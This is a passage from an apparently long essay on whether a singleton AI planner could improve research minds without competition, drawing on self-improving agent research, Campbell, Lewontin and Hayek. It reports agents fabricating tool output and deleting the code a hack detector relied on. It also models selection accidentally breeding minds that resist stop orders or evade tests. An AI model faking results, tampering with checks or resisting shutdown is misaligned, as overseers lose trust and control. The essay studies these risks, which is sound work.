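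Zhang and colleagues found a plainer case of misleading success when they used the system on a different problem. With very long inputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool's output without having used the tool. For example, it would report convincingly that six tests had passed when none had run. The researchers inserted special markers whenever the agent really used a tool, so markers in the model's own text showed that it was imitating tool use. They told the agents not to change the markers and scored each agent from 0 to 2 on how well it avoided such imitation.

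Over 150 rounds, one line of agents learned to detect and remove the invented output, and reached a score of 1.67. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two changes by removing the code that recorded the markers the detector relied on. The detector then found nothing, although the invented output continued. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking. It occurred even though they had hidden the detector's code while the agents rewrote themselves, and they report that it was more frequent when the code was not hidden.

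A planner that looked only at the scores would have copied the cheat and discarded the honest agent. The researchers caught the cheat by reading the code. This favours design, because someone who understands how a variant works can reject it despite a perfect score. But understanding how a mind works is harder than reading changes to a few hundred lines of code.

### Later self-improving systems

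The original system could never rewrite one part of itself, the rules for keeping the archive and picking parents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), newer systems such as Hyperagents make the procedure for modifying agents editable too. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents improve by sharing experience, so one agent's trials can help the others.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by rating agents on how productive their clades are (in biology, a clade is an ancestor and all of its descendants). An agent with a mediocre score can therefore still be a valuable parent. The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

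These systems make better use of trials but don't go back to relying on proof. The clade rating uses results so far to predict which lines of agents will be worth more trials, much as a scientist uses a rough theory to choose the next experiment.

### What experiments cost in AI research

Zhang and colleagues left the language model unchanged partly because training a new one takes so much computing power. Developers who want to test a change to the training itself have to use computing power on training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that AI companies often use a large part of their computing power for experiments. It lists this computing power among the inputs that could hold back AI systems working to improve AI, along with human labour for any parts of research the systems can't do.

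Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of three or more each year, mostly through many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs. Small improvements take the most trials to detect, which suggests why so many experiments are necessary.

If research minds became very cheap, perhaps more thought could make up for fewer experiments. Economists describe this kind of trade-off by an elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose research output depends equally on labour L and computing power C:

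output = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If σ is close to zero, labour and computing power are like bicycle frames and wheels, and extra frames are useless without more wheels. If σ is well above one, either can largely replace the other. The table shows what happens to output when labour increases a thousandfold and computing power stays the same:

| σ | Output multiplied by |
|---|---|
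| Close to 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 266 |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power in AI research, and got conflicting results from two models. In the baseline model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so AI systems might speed up research enormously without many more chips. The second model accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments and gives a σ of about zero.

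The difference matters because the largest training runs keep growing. When a company's computing power grows tenfold, it can run ten times as many experiments if small ones are good enough, but no more than before if useful experiments must also be ten times larger. So the choice between the two models depends largely on how well results from small AI models predict those from large ones, and the mixed record of scaling laws doesn't settle that. Whitfill and Wu say that their data on research computing and wages are limited, and they hope to run randomized trials.

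If the elasticity is near zero, thinking harder would do little to reduce the number of trials a singleton needs. A million extra research minds would add nothing unless it also built more computers. Improving the minds might have a different effect from adding more of them. The best model in Jaffe and Sherburn's test saved computing power by choosing its experiments well, though nobody has shown this for the largest training runs.

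Adding minds can also be wasteful because people who work in parallel often duplicate one another's efforts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this effect in its model of AI research as a "stepping-on-toes" parameter, λ. If λ is 0.5, doubling the research effort increases the rate of progress by only 41%. A million copies of one mind would probably duplicate more work than a million different people would. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, so it doesn't help to decide between Whitfill and Wu's estimates.

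Trials of a fixed size are getting much cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient programs cut the cost of running the same AI workload at least fourfold each year. At that rate, the $22,000 search would cost about $86 after four years. They add that more advanced systems might need much more computing, which could cancel the saving. In that case, each new generation of systems would cost as much to test as the last, even though a planner could repeat its old experiments for almost nothing.

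### Experiments that take their own time

More computing power doesn't help if the slow part of an experiment happens outside the computer. Genewein and colleagues call this the Embodied Bottleneck, and it would delay even very fast digital researchers.

Suppose an AI needs ten rounds of work to find a good battery material, and each round takes a week of thought and four weeks in the laboratory, for a total of 50 weeks. If the AI thinks a thousand times faster, the project still takes just over 40 weeks. A hundred extra laboratories would let it test more materials in each round but wouldn't make the batteries age any faster. To finish much sooner, it has to choose its experiments well enough to need fewer rounds. With five rounds, it would finish in about 20 weeks. Even with perfect foresight, it would still need one round to test the material.

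Genewein and colleagues don't claim to know how strong the effect will be. They point out that growth in finite systems usually slows long before it becomes infinite, and that the automation of AI research has only just begun, so nobody knows when the slowdown would set in. They recommend measuring it as it happens.

A far more capable planner might need fewer trials than today's developers do. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the cost of their search to the limited reasoning of the language models, and they expect better reasoning to make it more efficient. They also mention that newer models do well on current coding benchmarks with simpler code around them, so some of what their search found may already be unnecessary. The eighty attempts they made in 2025 reflect the foresight of that year's models, and a singleton might find an equally good agent in eight attempts or write it on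 the first.

Two of the difficulties seem more likely to last. First, no planner, however clever, can use a proof to check the proof's own axioms, so if those axioms are about batteries, someone has to have measured a battery. Second, a more capable planner will usually be testing more capable minds. The agent that removed the markers defeated a detector whose code it hadn't seen, and the researchers noticed because they understood programs better than it did. A singleton whose research minds are as clever as its inspectors would lose that advantage, and it might need many more trials than Zhang and colleagues did to be equally sure of what it had bred.

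## Whether testing variants brings selection back

Premise 5 of the argument for selection is that trying variants and keeping the best is selection. If so, a singleton that froze competition among its minds and then tested new versions of them would bring selection back. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell defended a broader claim, that every real gain in knowledge comes from a process of this kind.

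### Blind variation

According to Stein and Lipton (1989), Campbell started from three kinds of fit: between organisms and their surroundings, between what people see and what is there, and between scientific theories and the world. He explained all three by what he called blind variation and selective retention. A process produces variants without any information about which will succeed, most of them fail, and some mechanism preserves the rest.

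Variation can be blind without being random. A thief who tries every code on a stolen bank card, from 0000 to 9999, follows a strict order but does not know which code will work.

Campbell's reason was that going beyond existing knowledge must involve "fumbling in the dark". Gary Cziko points out in *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter of *Without Miracles*, that the thesis may then be true by definition, because anyone who already knew that a change would work would have nothing left to discover. The thesis is a claim about the world only if knowledge could also grow in some other way.

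A test sometimes shows directly what to change, so there is no need to select among variants. Cziko's example is a locksmith who pushes a brass blank into a lock and uses the marks on it to cut a key, without making any wrong keys first. Similarly, if version B of the research mind reads every temperature two degrees too high, an engineer can compare its thermometer with a good one and subtract two, without trying a hundred corrections and keeping the best. Cziko calls such processes instruction, and he concludes that Campbell goes too far if he means that all fit comes from selection.

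Cziko still thinks Campbell is right about really new knowledge, because familiar parts combine into things whose properties nobody could have predicted from the parts. Sodium reacts violently with water and chlorine is poisonous, but together they make table salt. As a general rule, the claim that nobody could predict such properties is too strong. In the prediction tests described earlier, AI agents ranked unpublished lithium solutions by conductivity almost perfectly before seeing any results.

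Campbell's defenders reply that such predictions rest on earlier trials. Principia Cybernetica's *The Principle of Blind Variation* accepts that people tackling a practical problem usually have some idea of what will work, but holds that they got it from earlier trial and error. Dennett (1974) gives a reason to expect this in *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away*. An account that relies on an intelligent creator, or on clever little people inside the head, doesn't explain intelligence, and Darwin's theory shows how to do without them.

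That is a good argument about where the first knowledge came from, but it implies little about what a singleton has to do next. Its engineers can use what people learned from past trials without repeating the trials, and they would keep that knowledge if competition were frozen. The defender also has to show that this knowledge will eventually stop being enough, which is a claim about the limits of foresight and needs its own evidence.

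The dispute has lasted partly because few people defined "blind", an omission that Simonton blames for more than half a century of stalemate in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*. He describes each idea by how likely someone was to produce it, how useful it turned out to be, and what they already knew about its usefulness. Blindness is then a matter of degree. For example, the language model that diagnosed failures in the Darwin Gödel Machine was only partly blind.

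### Testing ideas in the head

Some learners can reject a bad idea without acting on it. In the 1990s, the philosopher Daniel Dennett arranged learners in a "Tower of Generate and Test", which Godfrey-Smith summarizes in *Towers and Trees*. Darwinian creatures, at the bottom, adapt only through mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error during their lives. Popperian creatures evaluate options internally and try only the better ones in the world. Gregorian creatures, at the top, also use social tools, especially language.

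Dennett named the third group after the philosopher Karl Popper, who, as Kerr (2006) quotes him, said that this improvement "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". An animal that imagines jumping a ravine and decides against it rejects the idea without risking its life. Campbell had a similar idea, the vicarious selector, which Principia Cybernetica lists among the three basic ideas of his framework. An organism uses knowledge it has already acquired to reject some variants that the outside world would otherwise eliminate.

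Engineers do the same thing when they use a predictor to reject weak ideas for improving the research minds, and nobody who wants to freeze competition among minds wants to stop them.

With digital minds, though, it can be hard to tell testing an idea from testing a mind, because the most accurate model of a variant is a running copy of it.

### Better than random

In *Worse Than Random* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that randomness is not itself a source of improvement. He imagines a lock with four positions and 20 numbers for each, or 160,000 combinations. Someone who keeps entering 0-0-0-0 will almost certainly never open it. Entering random combinations takes 160,000 tries on average, but going through them in order, without repeating any, takes only about 80,000.

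Knowing more about the lock helps further. Many dials accept a number that is off by up to two in either direction, so working through neighbouring numbers wastes most of the tries, and random guessing would usually be faster. But a lockpicker who knows this can try only every fifth number. If the dial has 50 numbers and the combination has three, that leaves 1,000 combinations to try instead of 125,000.

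Yudkowsky concludes from this that, in general, random choices improve a method only if some step of it was doing worse than chance, and that anyone who knows enough to recognize this can usually use the same knowledge to find a better method that isn't random. He applies this to hill-climbing, in which a program tries small changes to its best solution so far and keeps those that help. The program works because good solutions tend to have other good solutions near them. When it works badly, the programmer revises how it chooses which changes to try, rather than looking for a better source of random numbers.

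He allows two exceptions. The first is that finding the best next try can take more work than it saves. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, a follow-up, he quotes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who thought that a non-random method can always do better than a random one "but requires more thought". A reader commented on the follow-up that programmers use random methods to test whether large numbers are prime, because the non-random one is too slow in practice.

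The second exception is when an opponent can predict your choices. Any fixed way of playing rock-paper-scissors loses to a cleverer player who knows exactly how you choose, while random play loses only a third of the time. Yudkowsky uses this to explain a theorem that seems to contradict him. In the theorem, a planner listens to n forecasters, who each answer yes or no, and halves a forecaster's weight after every mistake. If the best forecaster makes m mistakes, a planner that always follows the heavier side makes at most about 2.41(m + log₂ n) mistakes. A planner that picks a side at random, in proportion to the weights, has an expected total of at most about 1.39m + 2 ln n. With 16 forecasters and ten mistakes by the best of them, the limits are about 34 and 19.

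Both limits apply to the worst case, in which the world behaves like an opponent who can foresee the planner's reasoning but not its coin tosses. The lower limit would not hold if the opponent could also foresee the coin tosses. Yudkowsky therefore expects the non-random planner to do better on ordinary problems.

Unlike battery materials, minds under test might try to outwit the tester. A singleton would do better to inspect its research minds on random days than on the first of every month. The exception is therefore more useful for deciding when to inspect a mind than which mind to build.

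Yudkowsky's argument still leaves a need for trials. His best lockpicker may have to enter 160,000 combinations, and has no more guidance than the thief with the bank card until one works. But the argument removes one reason for letting minds vary at random, because engineers who know anything about minds can choose a more informative set of variants than chance would give them.

### Which kinds of testing are selection

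In the loosest sense every test is selection, since striking out failed hypotheses and killing off failed creatures can be the same calculation. Biologists usually mean something narrower. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, quotes three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970:

1. The individuals in a population differ.
2. Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates.
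3. Parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that do so too.

In short, these are variation, differential reproduction and inheritance. The table applies them to five ways of testing.

| Case | Variation | Inheritance | Differential reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer simulates 1,000 bridge designs and builds the best | Yes | No, the designs have no offspring | No, the engineer builds one bridge |
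| A planner revises one mind after each test | Only over time | Each revision keeps most of the last | No, there is only ever one mind |
| A program keeps an archive of variants and modifies them | Yes | Yes, though imperfect | Yes, high scorers become parents more often |
| A planner copies minds in proportion to their scores | Yes | Yes | Yes, the planner decides the rates |
| Minds control their own copying | Yes | Yes | Yes, nobody decides the rates |

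The bridges are a clear case of testing without selection in Lewontin's sense. Arthur compares this kind of choice to a sieve. If someone pours beads through finer and finer meshes, the smallest come out at the bottom, but the finest mesh alone would have given the same result. Nothing new appears between meshes, whereas in cumulative selection new variants build on what earlier rounds kept.

Arthur shows how much this matters with an example from the biologist Richard Dawkins. A lock has 23 wheels with 26 letters each and opens at METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. Spinning all the wheels once a second would take about 10²⁵ years on average to open it. If each letter stays in place once it is right, the lock opens in about ten minutes even if the wheels have to come right one after another, and in about a minute and a half if the order doesn't matter.

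This works only because the lock shows which letters are correct. The thief's bank card gives no such clue, so each failure rules out just one code. An engineer could also breed a second thousand bridges from the best ten of the first. The designs would then meet all of Lewontin's conditions inside the computer, and breeding them would help if good bridges resemble one another.

The second case is the hardest to classify. In *Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, Levins and Lewontin distinguish two ways a collection of things can change. The members can stay the same while some kinds persist and others disappear, or the members themselves can change. As far as Levins and Lewontin know, only the evolution of living organisms works the first way. A planner that copied minds according to their scores would be another example of the first way, but a planner that keeps revising a single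 mind is changing a member, which is the second way.

Arthur would still count some revisions of a single mind as cumulative selection. His definition requires that a thing's features vary at random, that some states last longer than others, and that changes don't come so fast that earlier gains disappear. It doesn't require a population or reproduction. His examples include Pando, a grove of aspens that is a single plant. New stems come up within about 40 metres of old ones and last longer where the soil is better, so the grove gradually takes on a shape that suits the land.

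He also includes the training of neural networks, whereas Cziko treats it as instruction. Cziko's label seems more useful here. At each step, the training method calculates from the data which way to change every number in the network, much as the marks on the brass blank show where to cut, rather than trying out thousands of changes and keeping the good ones. The random choice of data adds some noise, which Arthur relies on, but the calculation provides most of the direction.

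The same distinction applies to the revised mind. If the planner makes random changes and reverses those that lower the score, the process is cumulative selection by Arthur's definition. If engineers use each failure to work out what to repair, the process is closer to learning. Arthur avoids the word "learning" for his own process, noting that people don't learn French by speaking gibberish to French people until they answer.

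An archive of program variants like the Darwin Gödel Machine's meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection less fully than a population of animals does. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rule for choosing parents also favoured agents with few children, and its archive kept every working agent.

Premise 5 is therefore false for the bridges, arguable for the revised mind and true for the last three cases. In the first two, a planner can test as much as it likes without any minds competing for a place in the next generation. But Lewontin's conditions don't distinguish between a planner that copies minds according to their scores and minds that copy themselves. That difference may matter most to someone who wants to control how minds develop.

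### Domesticated and feral minds

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks used Lewontin's conditions to argue that natural selection will act on AI systems, because there are many of them, some are fitter than others, and developers keep and copy the features of the successful ones. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures. Altruism evolves mainly among relatives or where favours are repaid. Hendrycks doubts that far more capable machines would have either reason to be kind to people. He adds that competition will push companies and governments to adopt the most effective agents and hand over more and more decisions to them.

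Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that he uses two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions are enough to show that some kind of selection is happening, but the prediction of selfishness needs blind selection, in which whatever helps a creature survive and reproduce will spread. When a breeder decides which animals reproduce, the traits the breeder wants spread instead. Many breeds of dog met all of Lewontin's conditions but became meek, obedient and less selfish, because people killed the aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding.

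Domestication is usually judged by who controls reproduction. By that test, minds are domesticated if a planner uses their scores to choose which ones to copy, and have gone feral if they copy themselves without supervision. Domestication can also be partial, and many people put house cats in this category because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich also argue that AI development is less Darwinian than most biological evolution in other respects, since engineers make large planned changes and borrow features from unrelated systems.

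They warn that domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. An army could have complete control over the systems' reproduction and use it to breed them to kill. Breeders who don't understand how traits arise can also produce ones they never wanted, as when domesticated potatoes turned poisonous because a dormant gene became active again.

Much of their reply deals with companies that compete to sell AI. They point out that flying and nuclear power became safer in competitive industries, partly because passengers and regulators rewarded safety. They concede that AI has a wider range of uses and is harder to understand. The comparison changes for a singleton, which would have no rivals pressing it to cut corners but also no customers who could leave for a safer supplier, so the outcome would depend on the traits it chose to reward.

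A planner could also lose control of reproduction. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), a blog post, argues that the first AI system able to copy itself and give its descendants a stable design will start an evolving lineage. If the lineage gains copies faster than it loses them, it will grow exponentially, and even minds with no interest in reproducing will have to compete with it for resources. The post concludes that a future without such competition is probably unstable, since one lineage is enough to restart the competition. It doesn't predict hostile competition, because evolution often rewards cooperation.

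This is a reason to watch closely, but it doesn't show that freezing is impossible, since a singleton can by definition prevent threats to its rule. The singleton would have to act quickly, though, because a mind that doubles its numbers every day goes from one copy to about a million in 20 days.

Boudry and Friederich suggest that minds clever enough to escape would plan their own development rather than submit to the "bumbling process" of blind evolution. That may be true of one such mind, or of many that agree, but many with different plans could still be stuck in a competition that none of them wanted.

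### Breeding a trait nobody chose

A planner that fully controls copying can still select for a trait by accident. Suppose it ranks a million research minds by how many battery materials they find, keeps the top 10% and makes ten copies of each. The minds also differ in how hard they try to keep themselves running. Some store spare copies of themselves, or finish an experiment before obeying an order to stop. These minds lose less work, so they find slightly more materials.

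Say the correlation between this tendency and the score is 0.3, which means that the tendency accounts for only 9% of the variation in scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top 10% average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. Their tendency to secure their own survival is then, on average,

0.3 × 1.755 ≈ 0.53

standard deviations above the mean. If the copies inherit it fully, the next population starts at that level.

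After ten such rounds, the average has risen by about 5.3 standard deviations, so a typical mind now tries as hard to keep itself running as only one in 14 million did at the start. The planner didn't choose this and may have seen only that its minds were finding more materials.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- **New variation appears in every round.** The calculation assumes that it restores the original spread. If the planner only makes exact copies and the scores never change, ten rounds are just a sieve. After six rounds a million versions are down to one, the highest scorer. The best of a million scores is about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, so this version's tendency would be only about 1.5 above the mean on average.
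- **The copies inherit the whole difference.** Part of it might come from experiences that the planner doesn't copy. If only half is inherited, the rise is 0.26 a round, or 2.6 after ten rounds, which puts the average mind where about one in 240 was at first.
- **The correlation stays the same.** It might fall once minds spend so much time protecting themselves that they find fewer materials. It might also have been negative from the start, in which case the same arithmetic would breed the tendency out.

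The figure of 0.3 is only an illustration, and nobody knows what the correlation would be for real digital minds.

Gentler selection doesn't avoid the problem. If the planner keeps the top half of the minds instead of the top tenth, the unwanted tendency rises by only 0.24 standard deviations a round, but the scores also improve more slowly. As long as both are inherited, each standard deviation of improvement in the score raises the tendency by 0.3 standard deviations.

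The calculation bears on one of Boudry and Friederich's arguments. They consider the objection that selfish minds might hide their selfishness from whoever selects them, and answer that this assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. A Darwinian version would need selfishness to build up over many generations without the designers effectively countering it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that. A weak correlation could be such a reason, because it requires only that a useful habit goes unmeasured, not that any mind is selfish or deceptive at first.

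### What the planner can do about it

The most direct remedy is to screen for the tendency. If the planner can measure the tendency exactly, it can express both score and tendency in standard deviations and rank each mind by its score minus 0.3 times its tendency. This adjusted score has no correlation with the tendency, so the tendency stops rising. The number of materials still improves by 1.67 standard deviations a round, less than 5% below the 1.755 achieved without screening.

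By the standards behind Lehr's rule, detecting a correlation of 0.3 requires measuring only about 85 minds. It is harder to think of measuring the tendency in the first place and to make the test accurate.

Suppose the test correlates with the real tendency at only 0.5, but the planner treats it as exact and adjusts its scores just enough to make them uncorrelated with the test result. The real tendency still rises by 0.40 standard deviations a round. If the test's errors are random, the average test result will gradually rise in later rounds, and the planner can notice the problem. But if some minds inherit an ability to look harmless on the test, the planner selects for that too, and the average may not move at all. A planner that knew how inaccurate the test was could make a larger correction and hold the real tendency steady, giving up about 16% of the improvement.

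The planner could also keep the number of copies small, but this hardly changes what it breeds. If it tests ten minds and keeps only the best, the tendency still rises by about 0.46 standard deviations a round on average. The benefit is that ten minds can do less damage than a million, and inspectors have time to study each one. However, the planner loses most of the work that the other minds would have done, and with so few minds it will often mistake luck for ability.

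A third remedy is to discard the losers, so that they can't keep running, compete for computing power or copy themselves. This doesn't remove a tendency that the winners have. It can also slow improvement, since the Darwin Gödel Machine made little progress when it kept only its latest working agent. The planner can avoid that slowdown by storing the losers switched off. But if the minds are conscious, discarding them may amount to killing them. Minds that know what happens to losers also have one more reason to secure their own survival.

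Discarding variants also assumes that the planner can reach every copy. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in the summer of 2026 that AI agents under test had acted outside their test environments, so a planner can't count on a trial staying contained.

Redesigning between rounds addresses the cause more directly, because it interrupts inheritance. The engineers find out why the winners won and build those features into a fresh version of the original mind, rather than copying the winners. If each redesign removes half of the tendency that has built up since the beginning, the tendency levels off at about 0.53 standard deviations above its starting point, however many rounds follow.

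But if the engineers also lose half of what made the winners good, the scores level off too, at less than two standard deviations above the start. Ten rounds of plain copying would have raised them by almost 18. To keep the improvement and drop the tendency, the engineers have to know which features of a mind produce each. If they understood the minds they build that well, they could probably have skipped many of the trials.

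## Whether one planner can explore as well as many rivals

A singleton that has stopped competition can still run as many trials as its resources allow. Open competition would therefore be necessary only if many independent rivals found better variants than one planner could, or recognized them more reliably. Economists have argued about a similar question since 1920, when Ludwig von Mises claimed that a socialist state could not plan an economy efficiently without market prices for its machines and materials.

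### Hayek's two arguments

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that nobody could gather all the knowledge an economy uses into one place. For example, a shipper knows which steamer will sail half empty, and an estate agent knows of an opportunity that may be gone tomorrow. A central office would have to rely on statistics, which lump together things despite differences in location, quality and other details that may matter for a particular decision. Hayek concluded that such decisions should be left to the "man on the spot".

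That person also needs some information about the rest of the economy, and prices supply it in condensed form. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and thousands of people use less of it without knowing why the price rose.

Hayek conceded that a committee of well-chosen experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge, though someone would have to choose the experts. A singleton could have such experts study whether persistence improves research minds, since that is a fairly general question. Hayek's argument applies to local questions, such as which furnace is running too hot this week, so it is mainly a reason to leave daily decisions to the minds in each laboratory. A singleton can do that without letting them copy themselves.

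In a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, Hayek (2002) argued that competition also discovers facts that nobody would otherwise know or use. It would be absurd to hold a race if everyone already knew who would win, and people likewise find out which goods are worth making by trying to sell them. Many of their skills are abilities to notice opportunities. They couldn't list these skills for a government agency, and can use them only when prices show them where to look. In an organization, he said, only the managers' knowledge has any effect, and everyone serves a single ranking of goals. His claim about knowledge is too strong, because managers can delegate, as he allowed in his own 1945 essay.

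He admitted that nobody can measure how well competition works in the cases that matter, because that would require knowing everything it could have discovered. We can only compare societies that rely on competition with those that don't, and he thought the competitive ones had clearly done better. But the planned economies of the past also had poor information and badly motivated managers, so their record doesn't isolate the effect of having a single planner. Simulations haven't settled the question either. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares several ways of allocating resources but, by its own account, does not yet test them on a common discovery problem.

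### When AI can record local knowledge

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens the case for local decisions by turning know-how into data that a headquarters can copy and by letting the headquarters process far more data at once. A local shopkeeper might once have known best which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now find this out centrally from sales records.

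Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés. Each party decides how much effort to put into things that no contract can specify, such as learning a neighbourhood's tastes. They then divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could have joined. The managers can't work together without the headquarters. A manager who owns her café could earn something alone, which increases her share and gives her a reason to work harder.

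Let α be the fraction of the value of her effort that she could produce without the headquarters, and let λ be the factor by which central coordination multiplies that value. Central ownership is then certain to be better if

λ > 1 + 3α

If α is 0.2, coordination has to increase the value of effort by more than 60%. But if only the manager can hold the local knowledge, local ownership is better, because headquarters gains nothing by owning a café it can't run without her, and its ownership gives her less reason to learn. Once AI makes her knowledge transferable, the original condition applies again.

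With N managers and a headquarters that can process only K of their businesses, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Suppose the singleton has 1,000 laboratories and α is still 0.2. Central ownership is better if λ exceeds 12 when the singleton can process 100 of them, or 1.2 when it can process all of them. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may also be better at lower values of λ.

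The model covers effort and coordination but not invention, such as coming up with a new kind of café. Its case for local ownership also rests on incentives that may not apply to digital minds. If the singleton can design research minds that work hard without owning anything, it has one less reason to give them control.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several exceptions. AI may handle rare situations badly because it has little data about them. A rover on Mars has to act alone when it can't wait for signals from Earth. Even machines can't write contracts that cover every contingency, and laws or preferences may keep some decisions with people. They add that local decisions may be better in periods of turbulence, innovation or uncertainty. Much of what a planner hopes to learn from trials falls under this last exception.

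Their early evidence has the same limitation. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used central software to decide when each shop should mix dough and hand out free samples. The four largest firms' share of US retail has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. These examples suggest that central direction is good at repeating a business that already works. The chains also had competitors, which could have taken their customers if the central system had worked badly.

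Defenders of Hayek reply that better data processing does not answer his argument. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* argues that he was distinguishing between kinds of knowledge, and objects to treating the problem as only one of sending information to the centre fast enough. Zou, in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, accepts that AI strengthens the case for some planning but maintains that Hayek's argument still holds. In July 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines made a similar argument against centralized intelligence, saying that productive knowledge is tacit, local and fleeting, and that people hold it privately because they acquired it through their work (quoted in DBx 2026, on the blog Cafe Hayek).

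Digital minds would weaken this reply. If one research mind learns to recognize a furnace that is about to fail, the singleton can copy that mind without anyone having to put the skill into words. Some local knowledge would still be out of date before it reached the centre. Hayek's argument about discovery is the more serious difficulty, because the singleton can't copy knowledge that no mind has yet acquired.

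### Variety from within

A single planner can easily imitate some of the variety that rivals provide. Genetic mutations, for example, are roughly random, and a planner can make random changes to a mind too. Entrepreneurs and scientists are harder to replace, because some pursue an unlikely idea for years and end up much further from current practice than a few random changes would take them. To get the same benefit, the planner needs minds that disagree with it for a long time. It also has to bring their discoveries into common use without its civilization breaking into factions.

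Large companies are usually bad at exploring new ideas, and new businesses tend to do better outside them. Part of the reason is a conflict of interest, since a new product may take customers from an old one, and its inventors want a larger share of the profits than the company will give them. A singleton whose minds shared its aims would have fewer of these conflicts. It could also have the resources to explore many more ideas than any company can.

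A planner can also avoid duplicated work. Suppose 100 ideas are worth trying, and each of 100 rivals picks one at random without consulting the others. On average, they try about 63 different ideas between them, while a planner that assigns a different idea to each team covers all 100.

A central planner can use competition within its own design, as DeepMind did on a small scale with AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. DeepMind trained it partly by having a league of agents with different strategies play against one another. The researchers created all the agents and chose the overall goal. This worked in a game where everybody agrees what counts as winning.

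A singleton with enough technology could probably generate most of the variety it needs. But this is a judgement about systems nobody has built, and one planner's trials could still be worse than those of independent rivals in at least three ways.

### Shared mistakes

One planner's teams may all make the same mistake. If 20 teams each have a 10% chance of finding a much better battery chemistry, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

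Suppose that all 20 teams rely on an assumption about electrolytes that has a 50% chance of being true. If it is true, each team has a 20% chance of success, and if it is false, none can succeed. Each team's overall chance is still 10%, but the probability that at least one succeeds falls to 49%. Adding a team with a different assumption might raise that probability above 50%, which no number of additional teams with the same assumption could do.

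Shared mistakes are a particular danger for a singleton that staffs its teams with copies of one mind, although even the different AI models that ranked hidden experiments tended to make the same mistakes. A singleton's teams could also all dismiss the same ideas as too silly to investigate, and then none of them would notice what they were missing.

How widely a group of teams explores depends on whether the teams reason differently, which separate ownership doesn't guarantee. Rival companies hire from the same universities, read the same papers and copy whoever is ahead. If twenty companies built their research minds from the same original, their ideas could be as correlated as those of twenty teams under one planner.

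### Favoured projects

A company with a bad idea eventually runs out of money unless somebody rescues it, but a singleton can keep funding a bad idea. If its engineers have spent ten years on a new kind of memory, they can explain each failure and ask for another year, especially if their reputations depend on the result.

The planner can set a rule in advance, such as ending the project if the new memory hasn't beaten the old one within three years. But no higher authority can make a singleton keep its own rules. The planner could give the decision to evaluators who gain nothing from either outcome. If the evaluators were digital minds, it could store copies of them before the project began and wake the copies at the end, so that ten years of excuses would not have influenced them.

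A single planner may also deny funding to projects that threaten a favourite. With many funders, a researcher rejected by one can apply to another. Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of backing a good but strange idea. If ten funders decide independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 65%. Bad ideas also benefit, since one that each funder has a 2% chance of backing has an 18% chance of being funded by at least one of the ten.

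Competition can end slow projects too early. A start-up may fail a year before its idea would have worked, while a patient planner could have waited.

### Judging by a single standard

Even a planner with varied teams and fair stopping rules might reward the wrong kind of progress. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, showed how this can happen with simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network controlled each robot, using six sensors that measured the distance to nearby obstacles and four that indicated the direction of the goal. The researchers evolved the networks with NEAT, a program that starts with simple networks and gradually adds connections.

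NEAT favoured robots that finished closer to the goal in one set of runs, and in another it ignored the goal and favoured robots that finished somewhere new. Novelty was the average distance between a robot's final position and the nearest final positions of other robots, including archived robots that had been unusual in their time. All other settings were the same. As a control, the researchers also selected robots at random.

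Both mazes had dead ends that led towards the goal. In the hard maze, robots had to move much further away from it before they could reach it. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal:

| Maze | Rewarding novelty | Rewarding closeness to the goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tested |

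In the medium maze, the search for novelty needed about 18,000 trials on average, while the search for the goal needed about 56,000. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal was no better than chance, because it filled dead ends near the goal with robots that couldn't reach it. Rewarding novelty worked because a dead end earned little reward once a few robots had reached it.

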